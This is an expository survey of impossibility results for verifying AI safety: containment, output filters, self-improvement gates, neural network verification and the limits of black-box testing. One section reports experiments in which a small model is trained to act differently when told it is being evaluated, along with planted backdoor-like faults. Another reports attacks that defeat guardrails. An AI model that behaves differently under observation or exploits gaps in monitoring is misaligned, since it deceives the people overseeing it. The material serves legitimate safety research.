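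A way out of one impossibility theorem may not work for another. In 1970 Sen proved that weak Pareto and unrestricted domain conflict with a minimal form of liberty, in which at least two people each have the final say over some private matter, such as which side to sleep on. Comparing people's utilities does not resolve this conflict, because a person's claim to decide how they sleep does not rest on caring about it more than the neighbours do, and weak Pareto applies to any unanimous preference, however strong or weak. Sen instead looked for a way to use people's own views about which should take priority to decide when liberty should give way to unanimous preference.

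## Claims that no procedure can decide whether an AI is safe

The best-known impossibility claim about AI safety applies the halting problem to a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any human. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that nobody can reliably contain such a system, because no program can work out in every case whether the system will do harm. The argument got wide press coverage after it appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021.

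### The containment argument

The argument generously assumes that somebody has already defined harm precisely, in a programming language. A program R reads an input D, which describes the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. Containing R means stopping it whenever running it on D would harm people and letting it run otherwise, so containment must be both sound and complete.

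The proof has four steps.

1. Take any program T and any input I. Write a program called HaltHarm that runs T on I in isolation, so that this part hurts nobody, and then performs a specific harmful act.
2. HaltHarm reaches the harmful act exactly when T stops on I.
3. Suppose some procedure could tell, for every program and input, whether running the program does harm. Applied to HaltHarm, it would tell whether T stops on I.
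4. T and I were arbitrary, so the procedure would solve the halting problem. No such procedure exists.

This result rules out a general method, and it is closely related to Rice's theorem. It does not yet involve superintelligence, since HaltHarm need not be intelligent. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program, that its possible inputs include every program together with that program's input, and that its language contains at least one harmful operation. From this they conclude that containment is impossible.

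The assumption gives a somewhat stronger theorem if we read it as describing a single system, U, that runs whatever program it receives and lets that program act on the world. No procedure can correctly tell, for every input to U, whether harm follows. This is an obstacle only for methods that must be right about every input, and a builder can build something other than U. U as a whole is also clearly unsafe, because it will do harm whenever someone gives it a harmful program.

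The assumption also treats simulating a program and letting it act on the world as one ability. A system can simulate every program without letting any of them act on the world, and the proof itself relies on this difference when it runs T in isolation. For example, a sealed interpreter runs other programs but contains no instruction for the harmful operation. Nobody can predict in general which of its runs will end, yet it is easy to prove that it never performs that operation. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable behaviour, but a system with undecidable behaviour can still be provably safe in other respects, as the interpreter is. Real harm is harder to rule out than a single operation, since a sealed system that answers questions can still give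 dangerous answers. That difficulty lies in defining harm, which the containment argument assumes someone has already done.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard such questions are with busy beavers, very simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No general procedure can recognise them, and at the time nobody had managed to prove that about 40 machines with only five states run forever. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled all the remaining five-state machines with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is still undecidable, but the collaborators only needed methods that worked on a finite list of machines.

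### What a builder still has to find

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge made much the same point in February 2021. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion, because the theorem concerns arbitrary programs and engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. In reply to the added assumption, CSER says that people could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. It adds that even a system better than humans at every routine task would not need to execute them, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

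This is a good answer to the theorem, but it doesn't show that a suitable system exists. A builder still has to find a particular program, define harm precisely enough to reason about it formally, prove that the program won't cause it, and have some reason to think the program is capable. The program that prints one sentence meets all these requirements except capability. Formally verified operating systems, another of CSER's examples, are also useful, but their engineers could write the code with a proof in mind. Developers train today's most capable AI systems instead of writing them line by line, and they don't choose the resulting structure to make proofs easier. CSER concedes that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice, and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

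Alfonseca and colleagues had considered restricted programs and dismissed them. Formal verification works in areas such as train scheduling, they wrote, but a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs a general-purpose language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. The two sides disagree about whether every system that useful must also be hard to verify, and neither proves its answer. People can write easily verified programs in a general-purpose language, so the need for one does not settle the question. But many AI agents now write and run their own code, so builders would have to impose CSER's condition about arbitrary subroutines deliberately, for instance by running such code only in a sandbox (a sealed environment) or after a strict check.

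### Systems that always stop

One way to impose such a condition is to restrict the domain. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no procedure can judge arbitrary AI systems. They consider only models that take an input of fixed length, L bits, and always stop with an output. They also assume a judge, a function that determines from the input and output whether the output is acceptable. It is then decidable whether a model's output is acceptable on every input, because one can run the model on all 2^L possible inputs and apply the judge each time. Ordinary neural networks qualify because they perform a fixed number of operations. The check is infeasible in practice, since even 300 bits, less than 40 characters of text, allow more inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe.

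The fixed input length is essential. Pérez-Acle shows this with a program that reads a number n, simulates some machine for n steps, and outputs 1 if the machine stops within those steps and 0 otherwise. The program always stops. It outputs 0 on every input exactly when the machine runs forever, so no procedure can decide for every such program whether it ever outputs 1. Melo and colleagues write that guaranteed halting also makes the other properties of a system decidable, which is true for their bounded inputs but not in general.

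The more practical proposal is an output filter. The judge checks each output the model produces, and if it rejects one, the system releases a default output that the judge accepts. The filtered system satisfies the judge on every input, because every output it releases has either passed the judge or is the default. Nobody has to understand the model, which can be any program that stops, and a timer can make any program stop. One method therefore works for every model in the class (∃ method ∀ system). It avoids the impossibility theorem by changing each system instead of classifying it.

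If the judge accepts a dangerous answer, the filter releases it, and the proof offers no protection. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. The filter also needs an acceptable default for every input. A chatbot can often refuse to answer, but a system that controls a car's brakes may have no output that is safe in every situation.

An agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop, carries out the actions the model chooses and feeds back the results. A judge that checks an agent's outputs one at a time will miss harm done by a series of outputs that are each acceptable. Melo and colleagues add that the loop may never end, so the judge may have no final output to check. They suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a limited number of steps, with perhaps 32 possible final states so that specialists can examine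 each one. They also suggest a utility function that penalises continued operation more and more heavily. This guarantees a stop only if the system maximises the function, which someone would have to verify first.

### Which rules finite evidence can confirm

A builder who wants to keep general programs can settle for a procedure that confirms only violations or only compliance. For a prohibition, a verifier can confirm violations. Pérez-Acle shows that some other rules do not allow even that. His confidentiality rule requires a program to publish the same output whichever of two values a secret has. His response rule requires a program to answer every request eventually. The table gives his results for procedures that never give a false confirmation.

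| Rule | Can a procedure confirm every violation? | Can a procedure confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output for both values of the secret | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |

No procedure can confirm every leak, even though a leak is something a program does. Consider a program that publishes 0 immediately if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it first runs some machine and publishes 0 only if the machine stops. The two outputs differ exactly when the machine runs forever, so a procedure that confirmed every leak could also confirm that a machine runs forever whenever it does, which is impossible. Similarly, no procedure can confirm every violation of the response rule, because a program that runs a machine and answers only when the machine stops will leave a request unanswered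 exactly when the machine runs forever.

Pérez-Acle also proves a general test for rules about visible behaviour. A procedure can confirm every case of compliance with such a rule if and only if some finite record of what the program has done guarantees compliance in each case, whatever the program does later, and another procedure can list the records that guarantee it. "It performed the operation" passes this test, but "it never performs the operation" fails. "It answers every request" also fails, because a finite record covers only finitely many requests.

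He advises people who write rules to require something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed attestation before it acts. Evidence can confirm compliance with such a rule, partly because the rule guarantees less. A program can sign an attestation and still do harm afterwards.

For the prohibition, the remaining option is to give up completeness and approve only some of the safe programs. Pérez-Acle's earlier example, the safe program that searches for its own approval, shows that every sound rulebook omits at least one safe program. That program is longer than the rulebook's checking code by a fixed amount, so lengthening the rulebook does not end the omissions. Every sound rulebook in fact omits infinitely many safe programs, because if only finitely many were missing, someone could add them by hand and make the rulebook complete. Whether this matters to a builder depends on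 which programs are missing. The program in the proof does nothing useful, and in Pérez-Acle's simulations few randomly generated programs caused trouble of this kind.

### What a time limit costs

When a rule covers only the first T steps of a run, a checker can run the program for T steps and see whether it breaks the rule. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. The proof uses a program, constructed for any proposed checker, that runs the checker on the program's own code. The program performs the forbidden operation if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if the verdict is "forbidden", so any verdict that leaves it enough time to act is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore run for roughly T steps on this program, apart from a factor that depends on how efficiently programs can run other programs. A faster checker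 must abstain or make mistakes on some programs.

A real computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so after that many steps it has either stopped or started to repeat itself. Every question about its behaviour is therefore decidable in principle, but a checker that is always right needs on the order of 2^m steps for some programs.

A time limit also changes what a check establishes. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study gates, which are automatic procedures that accept or reject proposed updates to an AI system. They construct a series of updates that a perfect time-limited gate accepts, although each one makes the system worse. Suppose the first version can solve all ten tasks in a test, but none within the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the system fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, the score has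 risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the system can solve without a time limit has fallen from 10 to 5. No deception is involved. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally re-testing with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

### A list between what must run and what must not

Pérez-Acle then weakens the goal by requiring a gatekeeper to admit some programs and refuse others, while leaving it free to do either with the rest. If O is the set of programs it must admit and P is the set of all programs it may admit, then the set A of programs it does admit must contain all of O and nothing outside P (O ⊆ A ⊆ P). Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some decidable set lies between O and P. If the gatekeeper may keep a program waiting indefinitely, it is enough that some procedure can confirm the members of a set between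 O and P.

The proof is short because the set of programs a gatekeeper admits is itself the required set. The result is useful because it changes the question from whether the gatekeeper can classify every program to which programs it must admit. In Pérez-Acle's deliberately tiny example, the gatekeeper must admit every two-instruction program that loads a number and returns it. It can recognise these programs by reading them, and they break none of his three rules, so it can do its job perfectly.

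Letting the gatekeeper reject some safe programs does not always help. Suppose users label each program they submit "mandatory" or "optional", and the gatekeeper must admit every safe program labelled "mandatory". It may now reject infinitely many safe programs, but handling the mandatory ones is still the original problem, so no suitable list exists.

A company that wants approval for one AI system needs only a list that includes the system and evidence that it belongs there. With proof-carrying code, the submitter must provide that evidence as a safety proof attached to each program, and the gatekeeper only checks the proof.

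### One finite system and all finite systems

Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita, in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that these ways out move the problem without solving it. Under the paper's "Expressivity Invariant", any system expressive enough to count as AGI is too expressive for an algorithm to certify, and any verifier adequate to the task is too expressive to certify as well. Gumbau Mezquita also argues, against Melo and colleagues, that restricting AI to finite systems that always stop makes individual systems checkable, but not all of them together.

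The argument rests on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them. For example, a grid of moments and memory cells can describe a machine's complete run. A first-order sentence is a statement about such objects that uses "for all", "there exists" and the relations. Anyone can check whether a sentence holds in a given finite structure by going through its objects. Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can list all the sentences that hold in every finite structure and no others.

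To prove this, we write a sentence for each machine that describes a complete run ending in a stop. Some finite structure satisfies the sentence exactly when the machine stops, because an endless run does not fit in a finite structure. The sentence's negation therefore holds in every finite structure exactly when the machine runs forever. A procedure that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would eventually confirm, for each machine that runs forever, that it never stops, and no procedure can do that.

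Gumbau Mezquita correctly concludes that checking a property of one fixed finite system is decidable, while checking it across all finite hardware configurations is not. But this is another result that rules out only a general method. By the theorem, every sound procedure misses some sentence, but a builder chooses which sentence to prove. Any sentence provable in first-order logic holds in all structures, including all finite ones. For example, if a program contains no instruction for a forbidden operation and cannot acquire one, it will not perform that operation on any computer, however large. The proof for Melo and colleagues' filter does not depend on the model's size either. A builder can therefore prove some guarantees for all finite configurations at once, and one who plans to use a single known machine may not need to.

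### Whether a certified system has to stop changing

Gumbau Mezquita thinks the wider guarantee is necessary because an AGI would modify itself, and nobody knows which configuration it will become next. The paper models self-modification as an update rule that turns any program into its successor. The two main conditions are that what the successor computes depends only on what the old program computed, and that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and its successor must be unsafe too. The theorem is that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the next update will preserve its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status.

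From this the paper concludes that lasting certification is available only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. The conclusion doesn't follow. Call a program safe if it gives an answer on input 0. Let the update rule replace a program that answers k with one that answers k + 1, except that a program that answers 0 becomes one that never answers. This rule meets all the theorem's conditions. But if the system starts with a program that answers 1, its successors answer 2, 3, 4 and so on. The system's behaviour changes at every update, yet induction proves that it stays safe forever. The mistake is a quantifier shift, from a theorem about procedures that must work for every starting program to a conclusion about each changing system separately.

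A more realistic example is a system that adopts an update only if it comes with a proof that the new version is safe and keeps this requirement. A fixed checker verifies each proof. If the first version is safe and the checker is sound, every later version is safe too, and the system can keep changing as long as it finds updates with such proofs. Its update rule never turns a safe version into an unsafe one, so the theorem does not apply.

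Gumbau Mezquita grants that the impossibility "simply does not apply" if designers restrict the permitted updates, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement. The paper is more sceptical about proof-carrying updates, arguing that nothing guarantees that re-certification is correct in general. A sound checker does guarantee that what it accepts is correct, though a proof may not be available for every good update.

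Moser and colleagues prove that no gate, meaning a procedure that accepts or rejects updates to a system, can accept all genuine improvements and nothing else. Their proof uses an update that runs the gate on itself and then behaves in a way that makes the verdict wrong. Hiding the gate's code makes such an update harder to find but doesn't remove it, and a gate that makes random choices with a bounded error rate fails as well. A gate that requires a checkable proof of improvement always reaches a verdict and accepts only genuine improvements, but it rejects infinitely many others. The standard design of this kind is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, which rewrites its own code only after it finds a proof that the rewrite raises its expected utility. It is not known whether the rejected improvements include ones that a system needs to become highly capable.

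People still have to trust the safety specification and the proof checker. The proofs cover only the safety property as someone wrote it down, which has all the difficulties of the judge function. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent proof system of the relevant strength cannot prove its own consistency, so people need other grounds for relying on the checker. They need those grounds only once if the checker stays fixed, but the question would arise again for a system that tried to adopt stronger axioms.

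Another possibility is a statistical gate, which accepts or rejects each proposed update to a self-improving system. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) requires that, over an endless series of updates, the probabilities of accepting an unsafe one add up to a finite number and the probabilities of accepting a safe one add up to infinity. The paper proves that some gates cannot meet both conditions, but it also has constructive results, so here too, whether safety can be verified depends on the assumptions.

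Gumbau Mezquita's argument against using AI systems to supervise each other has a similar gap. The argument is that a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, so it needs a supervisor too, and so on without end. The theorem behind this assumes that every supervisor modifies itself under an update rule that can turn safe programs into unsafe ones. A proof checker need not modify itself. It verifies the steps of a proof without having to predict the behaviour of the system the proof is about, and it can remain the same small program while that system grows.

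### Gödel-style claims about guardrails

Guardrails are filters that block forbidden requests to an AI system. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* uses a Gödel-style argument to claim that any set of guardrails will miss some harmful prompts. One version of its theorem allows prompts of unlimited length. Another is meant for real systems, which have a finite context window (the most text a model can take in at once).

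Only finitely many prompts fit into such a window. If a policy gives each of them a definite verdict, a table can list every prompt with its verdict, and a guardrail that uses the table never makes a mistake. The theorem therefore cannot show that every guardrail misjudges some prompt. In its proof, the truth that the guardrail fails to confirm is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a forbidden prompt. This statement is about how far x can be compressed. The argument comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. If a checker could confirm such statements for large n, a program shorter than n could search for a confirmed example and output its x, which would contradict the confirmed statement.

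A guardrail may be able to detect and block a forbidden prompt even if it cannot confirm how compressible the prompt is. The version for unlimited prompts has the same gap, since a guardrail that blocks every prompt is useless but lets no attack through.

The proof for finite windows has further faults. If short programs can output all the forbidden prompts, the statement about x is false for every one of them. The checker then misses no true statement, but the paper counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker does not confirm the false one. If some forbidden prompts need longer programs, the argument requires n to be large compared with the search program. But a finite window limits n. Any x can be printed by a program that contains it, and once n exceeds the length of the longest such program, the statement is false for every prompt. If the checker is an enormous table, a search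 program that contains it is much longer than any n for which the statement could be true.

The paper's case is stronger in practice. A context window can hold many books, and nobody could compile or test a table of every text that fits. The paper also describes how attackers exploit ambiguous language, and cites a large public competition in 2025 in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. This is good evidence that existing guardrails fail. Proving that every computationally feasible guardrail must fail would take premises about the computation required, and the paper's theorems don't include any.

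## Claims that testing or limited computation cannot certify alignment

A property can be decidable and still take too long to check, as with the exhaustive check that Melo and colleagues describe. Several papers therefore argue from limits on time or on the number of tests. Those limits also affect finite systems that always stop, so these claims are more relevant to the AI systems people use.

### Agarwal's trilemma

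Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. Each system has an alignment score between 0 and 1, and it counts as aligned if the score reaches a set level. Agarwal proves two theorems:

- A verifier that is sound and complete is not fast.
- A verifier that is sound and fast is not complete.

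Both theorems rule out only the combination of all three properties in one verifier, so either alone establishes the trilemma, though Agarwal presents them as two separate barriers that together produce it. For every verifier, there is some system that it wrongly approves, wrongly rejects or takes too long to judge (∀ verifier ∃ system). This rules out a general method, but a builder may still choose a system that the verifier handles well.

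The first theorem rests on the difficulty of analysing neural networks and, for architectures that can run any program, on undecidability. Agarwal notes that language models with a fixed context window are not such architectures. The second theorem rests on a fast verifier being able to try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there are two systems that give the same outputs on all of them but have different alignment scores. If only one of the two is aligned, a sound verifier has to reject both, including the aligned one.

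### Nine questions or one comparison

Agarwal illustrates the theorems with simple systems. Each takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above the system's threshold, and 0 otherwise. A system is aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05, so that it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range. A system with threshold 0.04 is aligned, and one with threshold 0.06 is not. They disagree only on inputs above 0.04 and up to 0.06. A verifier that tries the nine inputs 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 gets 1 from both systems every time and cannot tell them apart.

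A verifier that can read the threshold only has to compare it with 0.05, which makes it sound, complete and fast for every system of this kind. The second theorem therefore needs an assumption that verifiers have access only to a system's outputs on the inputs they try (black-box access). White-box access includes the system's parameters and internal activity. Agarwal's definition of a verifier, a procedure that takes the system as input and gives a verdict, does not include this limit.

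Even a black-box verifier can do better by asking about the input 0.05, where the aligned system outputs 1 and the misaligned one outputs 0. This one question classifies every threshold correctly except 0.05 itself, where the system is aligned but outputs 0. If we let the systems also output 1 at the threshold, one question is always enough.

The proof fails for this modified family because the stated assumption is too weak. It guarantees only that two systems have different scores, but the proof needs one system on each side of the limit. For example, thresholds of 0.01 and 0.02 give different scores, but both systems are aligned.

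Agarwal also calculates that a black-box verifier with n questions wrongly rejects aligned systems across a range of thresholds at least 1/(2(n+1)) wide, which is 0.05 for nine questions. But the proof fixes the questions first and then places the limit in the middle of the largest gap between them. A real verifier can place its questions at the limit, which is part of the specification. It can also choose each question based on earlier answers. If it starts at 0.5 and halves the remaining range each time, nine questions locate any threshold to within 0.002.

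### Why network verification is hard

Agarwal's first theorem covers verifiers that can read a neural network's weights, which are much harder to interpret than a single threshold. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given region makes such a network break a simple linear rule.

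NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that is quick to check. Here the evidence is an input that breaks the rule. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some method can answer in polynomial time, which is what "fast" means above. A question is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every question in NP. An NP-hard question that is itself in NP is called NP-complete.

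Verifying a ReLU network can be hard because the network can encode a logic puzzle. For a puzzle with 100 clauses, each of the form "a or b or not c", the network takes one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. It computes a score for each clause, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the clause is true, and a penalty for each input strictly between 0 and 1. Its output is the sum of the scores minus the penalties, which reaches 100 exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. A fast way to verify that such networks never output 100 would therefore also be a fast way to solve every puzzle of this kind.

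As applied to networks, the first theorem therefore depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP, which most experts believe but no one had proved as of December 2026. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It rules out any single fast method that is right about every network, and its hard cases are networks with difficult puzzles built into them.

The second theorem cannot also cover verifiers that read the weights. If P equalled NP, a fast verifier could read any ReLU network and decide correctly whether some input breaks a linear rule. Agarwal considers this possibility and maintains that completeness would still fail, because the verifier could ask only a limited number of questions. If that argument worked for verifiers that read weights, its few lines would prove P ≠ NP. The two theorems are thus about different verifiers:

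| | Verifiers covered | Systems covered | Main premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theorem, for networks | All, including those that read the weights | All ReLU networks | P ≠ NP |
| Second theorem, repaired | Those that see only outputs | Any class with the pairs described in the next column | For every feasible set of tests, some aligned and some misaligned system agree on all of them |

### Attempts to make verification easier

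*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that there is a limit to how much easier verification becomes when a network has few inputs. Under a standard conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, verification time grows as a power of the network's size, and that power must increase with the number of inputs. Even approximating a network's largest output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

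Hard cases may matter little in practice if small random changes make them easy. This happens with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear optimisation, which takes exponential time on some specially built problems but is usually fast once a little random noise is added to them. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026), by Soltanalian, shows that even when random noise is added to every parameter of a network, no exact verification method is reliably fast, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly. The difficulty therefore extends to networks near those built to be hard, but the result covers only that neighbourhood, and ordinary training may rarely produce anything close to it.

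*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies guarantees that must also hold for every change to the weights within given limits, such as those memory faults can cause. The existing exact methods treat the weights as constants, which keeps the problem linear apart from the on-or-off state of each unit. These methods no longer work once the weights vary too, and the problem then appears to be harder than anything in NP.

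For some systems, the difficulty does not depend on P ≠ NP. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reports that checking simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer, the network design behind language models, is EXPSPACE-complete. Such problems provably have no polynomial-time method. But this result, too, is about all transformers of that kind. Großmann cites Agarwal to support the claim that alignment "is not solvable", then acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) likewise uses a computational barrier as one of five "pillars" of a broader impossibility claim.

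Gumbau Mezquita derives the same trilemma in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* for specifications in a richer logical language. The proof assumes P ≠ PSPACE, which is a weaker assumption than P ≠ NP. The paper concludes that some specifications cannot be verified in less than exponential time, but the assumption rules out only polynomial-time verification. The paper uses ordinary chess as its illustration, but the theorem about chess concerns boards of unlimited size and by itself implies nothing about the difficulty of the 8 × 8 game.

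### Keeping two properties out of three

Any two of the three properties are achievable together.

| Properties kept | Example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Exact solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou | Time can grow exponentially with the size of the network |
| Sound and fast | Bound propagation | It fails to approve some safe networks |
| Complete and fast | Approving every system | It approves unsafe systems |

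Exact solvers are practical for moderately sized components, such as a controller with a limited range of inputs. Agarwal also puts ratings based on human feedback in the last row. Every system that scores well enough is approved, but an aligned system might score badly, so these ratings are not complete in the theorem's sense. Testers can instead aim for a small probability of approving a misaligned system.

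Bound propagation starts from the range of each input to a network and calculates lower and upper bounds for every unit, layer by layer, up to the output. The true values always lie within these bounds, but the bounds can be loose because the simplest version of the method ignores how units depend on one another. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, it calculates that x − x lies between −1 and 1, although x − x is always 0.

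Agarwal tried this version on a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The rule required an output of at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. Bound propagation certified the rule on up to 49% of this square of inputs, but not on the larger portions tested. For the whole square, it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002.

Agarwal interprets this shortfall as the gap that the second theorem predicts. But bound propagation uses the network's weights, so the theorem does not apply to it. An exact check of this network is also easy. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines cut a square into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear within each piece, so checking the corners of every piece shows whether it obeys the rule. The network matched its target on only 95% of a grid of test points, so it may break the rule somewhere,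 in which case bound propagation was correct not to certify it.

Agarwal advises anyone making a safety claim to specify which property they are giving up, which inputs the guarantee covers and what lies outside them. This advice doesn't depend on the disputed theorem. For example, OpenAI said in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content, but that figure comes from an internal set of tests and puts no limit on behaviour outside them.

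### How many tests are enough

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) explicitly assumes that the tester sees only outputs and has no sample of the inputs the system will meet in use. It considers a system that misbehaves only on certain "trigger" inputs, which are rare in tests but common in use. For example, testers might try a self-driving car almost entirely on clear roads before someone buys it to drive in a snowy region.

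If one test input in 1,000 is a trigger, a tester who picks inputs at random needs 1,000 tests on average to find the first one. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the tester needs about 3,000 tests.

Suppose triggers make up one in 10,000 test inputs but half of all inputs in use, and an unsafe system does harm on every trigger. After 1,000 random tests, there is a 90% chance that the tester has seen no trigger, in which case the unsafe system looks exactly like a safe one. Srivastava's lower bound implies that any estimate of the rate of harm in use has an expected error of at least 0.11 for one of the two systems. This bound depends heavily on random sampling. If the tester can choose each input, it falls to about 0.00002.

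Srivastava's way out is a probe, a classifier that reads the system's internal state and predicts whether a trigger is present. The number of samples needed depends on the probe's accuracy instead of the rarity of triggers in tests. But this changes two assumptions, because the tester gets inputs from actual use as well as access to the internal state. A black-box tester with those inputs could run the system on them and average the harm, so the theorem does not show what access to the internal state adds.

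The correction for the probe's mistakes is only partly right. Suppose a probe is 90% accurate, 10% of inputs are triggers, and the system does harm on all triggers and nothing else. The probe flags 18% of inputs, and from this the method correctly calculates that 10% are triggers. But its formula for the rate of harm on triggers gives about 56% instead of 100%.

### Systems that recognise a test

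A system might also pick up cues that a test is under way and behave differently without them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about such systems from three assumptions:

- The tester observes behaviour in only finitely many interactions.
- The possible systems include some whose behaviour depends on cues about the test.
- Two of the possible systems behave identically in every tested interaction but differently in some others.

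The conclusion that the test cannot distinguish those two systems is almost the same as the third assumption. The proof only adds that identical behaviour gives each possible test record the same probability for both systems. The main question is therefore whether the third assumption is true of the systems that developers might actually produce. Inferring a person's preferences from their behaviour raises a similar problem.

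Which two systems a test fails to distinguish may depend on the test, so another test might separate them. Both systems may also be safe, for example if they differ only in how they greet people outside the tests. The theorem shows that a test cannot establish exactly which system was examined, but a regulator only needs to know whether the system is safe. For the theorem to show that a test cannot establish safety either, its third assumption would have to supply one safe and one unsafe system. Santos-Grueiro writes that the theorem is "not intended as a universal impossibility result" and does not call tests useless.

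A simulation shows how much failure rates in use can differ from those in tests. Agents crossed a grid containing deadly lava. Guardrails always marked the bridge during tests, but were present only half the time in use. One agent always took the safe path, while another took a risky shortcut when it saw few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

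Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was deployed. After training on about 1,500 examples, the model chose the intended label on every new prompt that used the original instructions. This shows that ordinary training can produce a real model of the kind the second assumption describes. The training examples explicitly taught the switch, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would develop one without being trained to.

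The switch also usually failed when Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions. The model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, gave no valid label in 1,920, and chose the deployment label just once. It had learned to react to particular wording and showed little sign of a general ability to recognise tests.

### Reducing the cues

Santos-Grueiro also proves a bound that suggests a way out. Let I be the information that a system's inputs carry about whether it is in a test or in use, when both are equally likely. Measured as mutual information in natural units, I is 0 if the inputs give no clue and about 0.69 if they always reveal which it is. The system can react only to what it receives, so its actions cannot carry more of this information than its inputs do. The probability of any kind of action can therefore differ between tests and use by at most √(2I).

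If I is 0.02, the bound is √0.04, or 0.2. An action that occurs in 1% of test cases could then occur in at most 21% of cases in use. A system with access to cues may still behave the same way in both settings. Once I reaches 0.5, the bound is 1, which allows any difference in behavior. Rare disasters require a much tighter bound, and limiting the difference to one in 1,000 would require I to be at most 0.0000005.

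*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) extends the bound from actions to expected harm. The proof works only if an action is equally harmful in testing and deployment, but the paper lets the harm depend on the setting. Deleting files may do no damage in a test environment but a great deal on a company's server, so a system that behaves identically in both can still cause different amounts of harm.

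It is usually impossible to calculate I for long interactions, so the second paper trains models so that a small probe cannot detect the relevant cue in their final layer. Santos-Grueiro tried this on two open-weight models with three deliberately created faults. These included agreeing with a false claim when the user appeared to believe the Earth was flat, and writing insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. The training could suppress the faults without measurable loss on the chosen tests of usefulness.

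However, the probe was a poor guide to success. In one model, its accuracy fell to chance well before the model stopped agreeing with the flat-Earth claim. In the insecure-code experiments, the fault disappeared while the probe could still detect the cue. A probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the information is gone, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim to guarantee that it is.

### Looking inside or narrowing the possibilities

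Evidence from inside the model could distinguish two systems that give the same answers in tests but compute them differently. Santos-Grueiro presents this as a direction for research and does not claim that current tools can support guarantees. Reading a threshold is enough in Agarwal's example because we know exactly what the threshold does, but nobody has an equally clear account of what a large language model's weights do.

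The remaining way out is to limit the set of possible systems. Two measurements identify a line if we already know it is straight, and one question can be enough for Agarwal's threshold systems. Similarly, finite tests could be conclusive for systems too simple to react to context. Language models do react to context, so a builder would need another reason to rule out systems that pass the tests and misbehave elsewhere. A general preference for simple explanations does not justify ruling them out, since even a small model can learn to change its behaviour in response to a cue.

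Some results concern reducing harm instead of certifying its absence. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) claims that if training makes harmful outputs rarer but never impossible, every filter with a limited number of queries to the model lets some harm through. The claim also requires that the filter remain useful, since a filter that always refuses lets nothing through. The paper's discussion section says that its results "do not claim that alignment is impossible".

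## Claims that no capable AI can be safe, trusted or controlled

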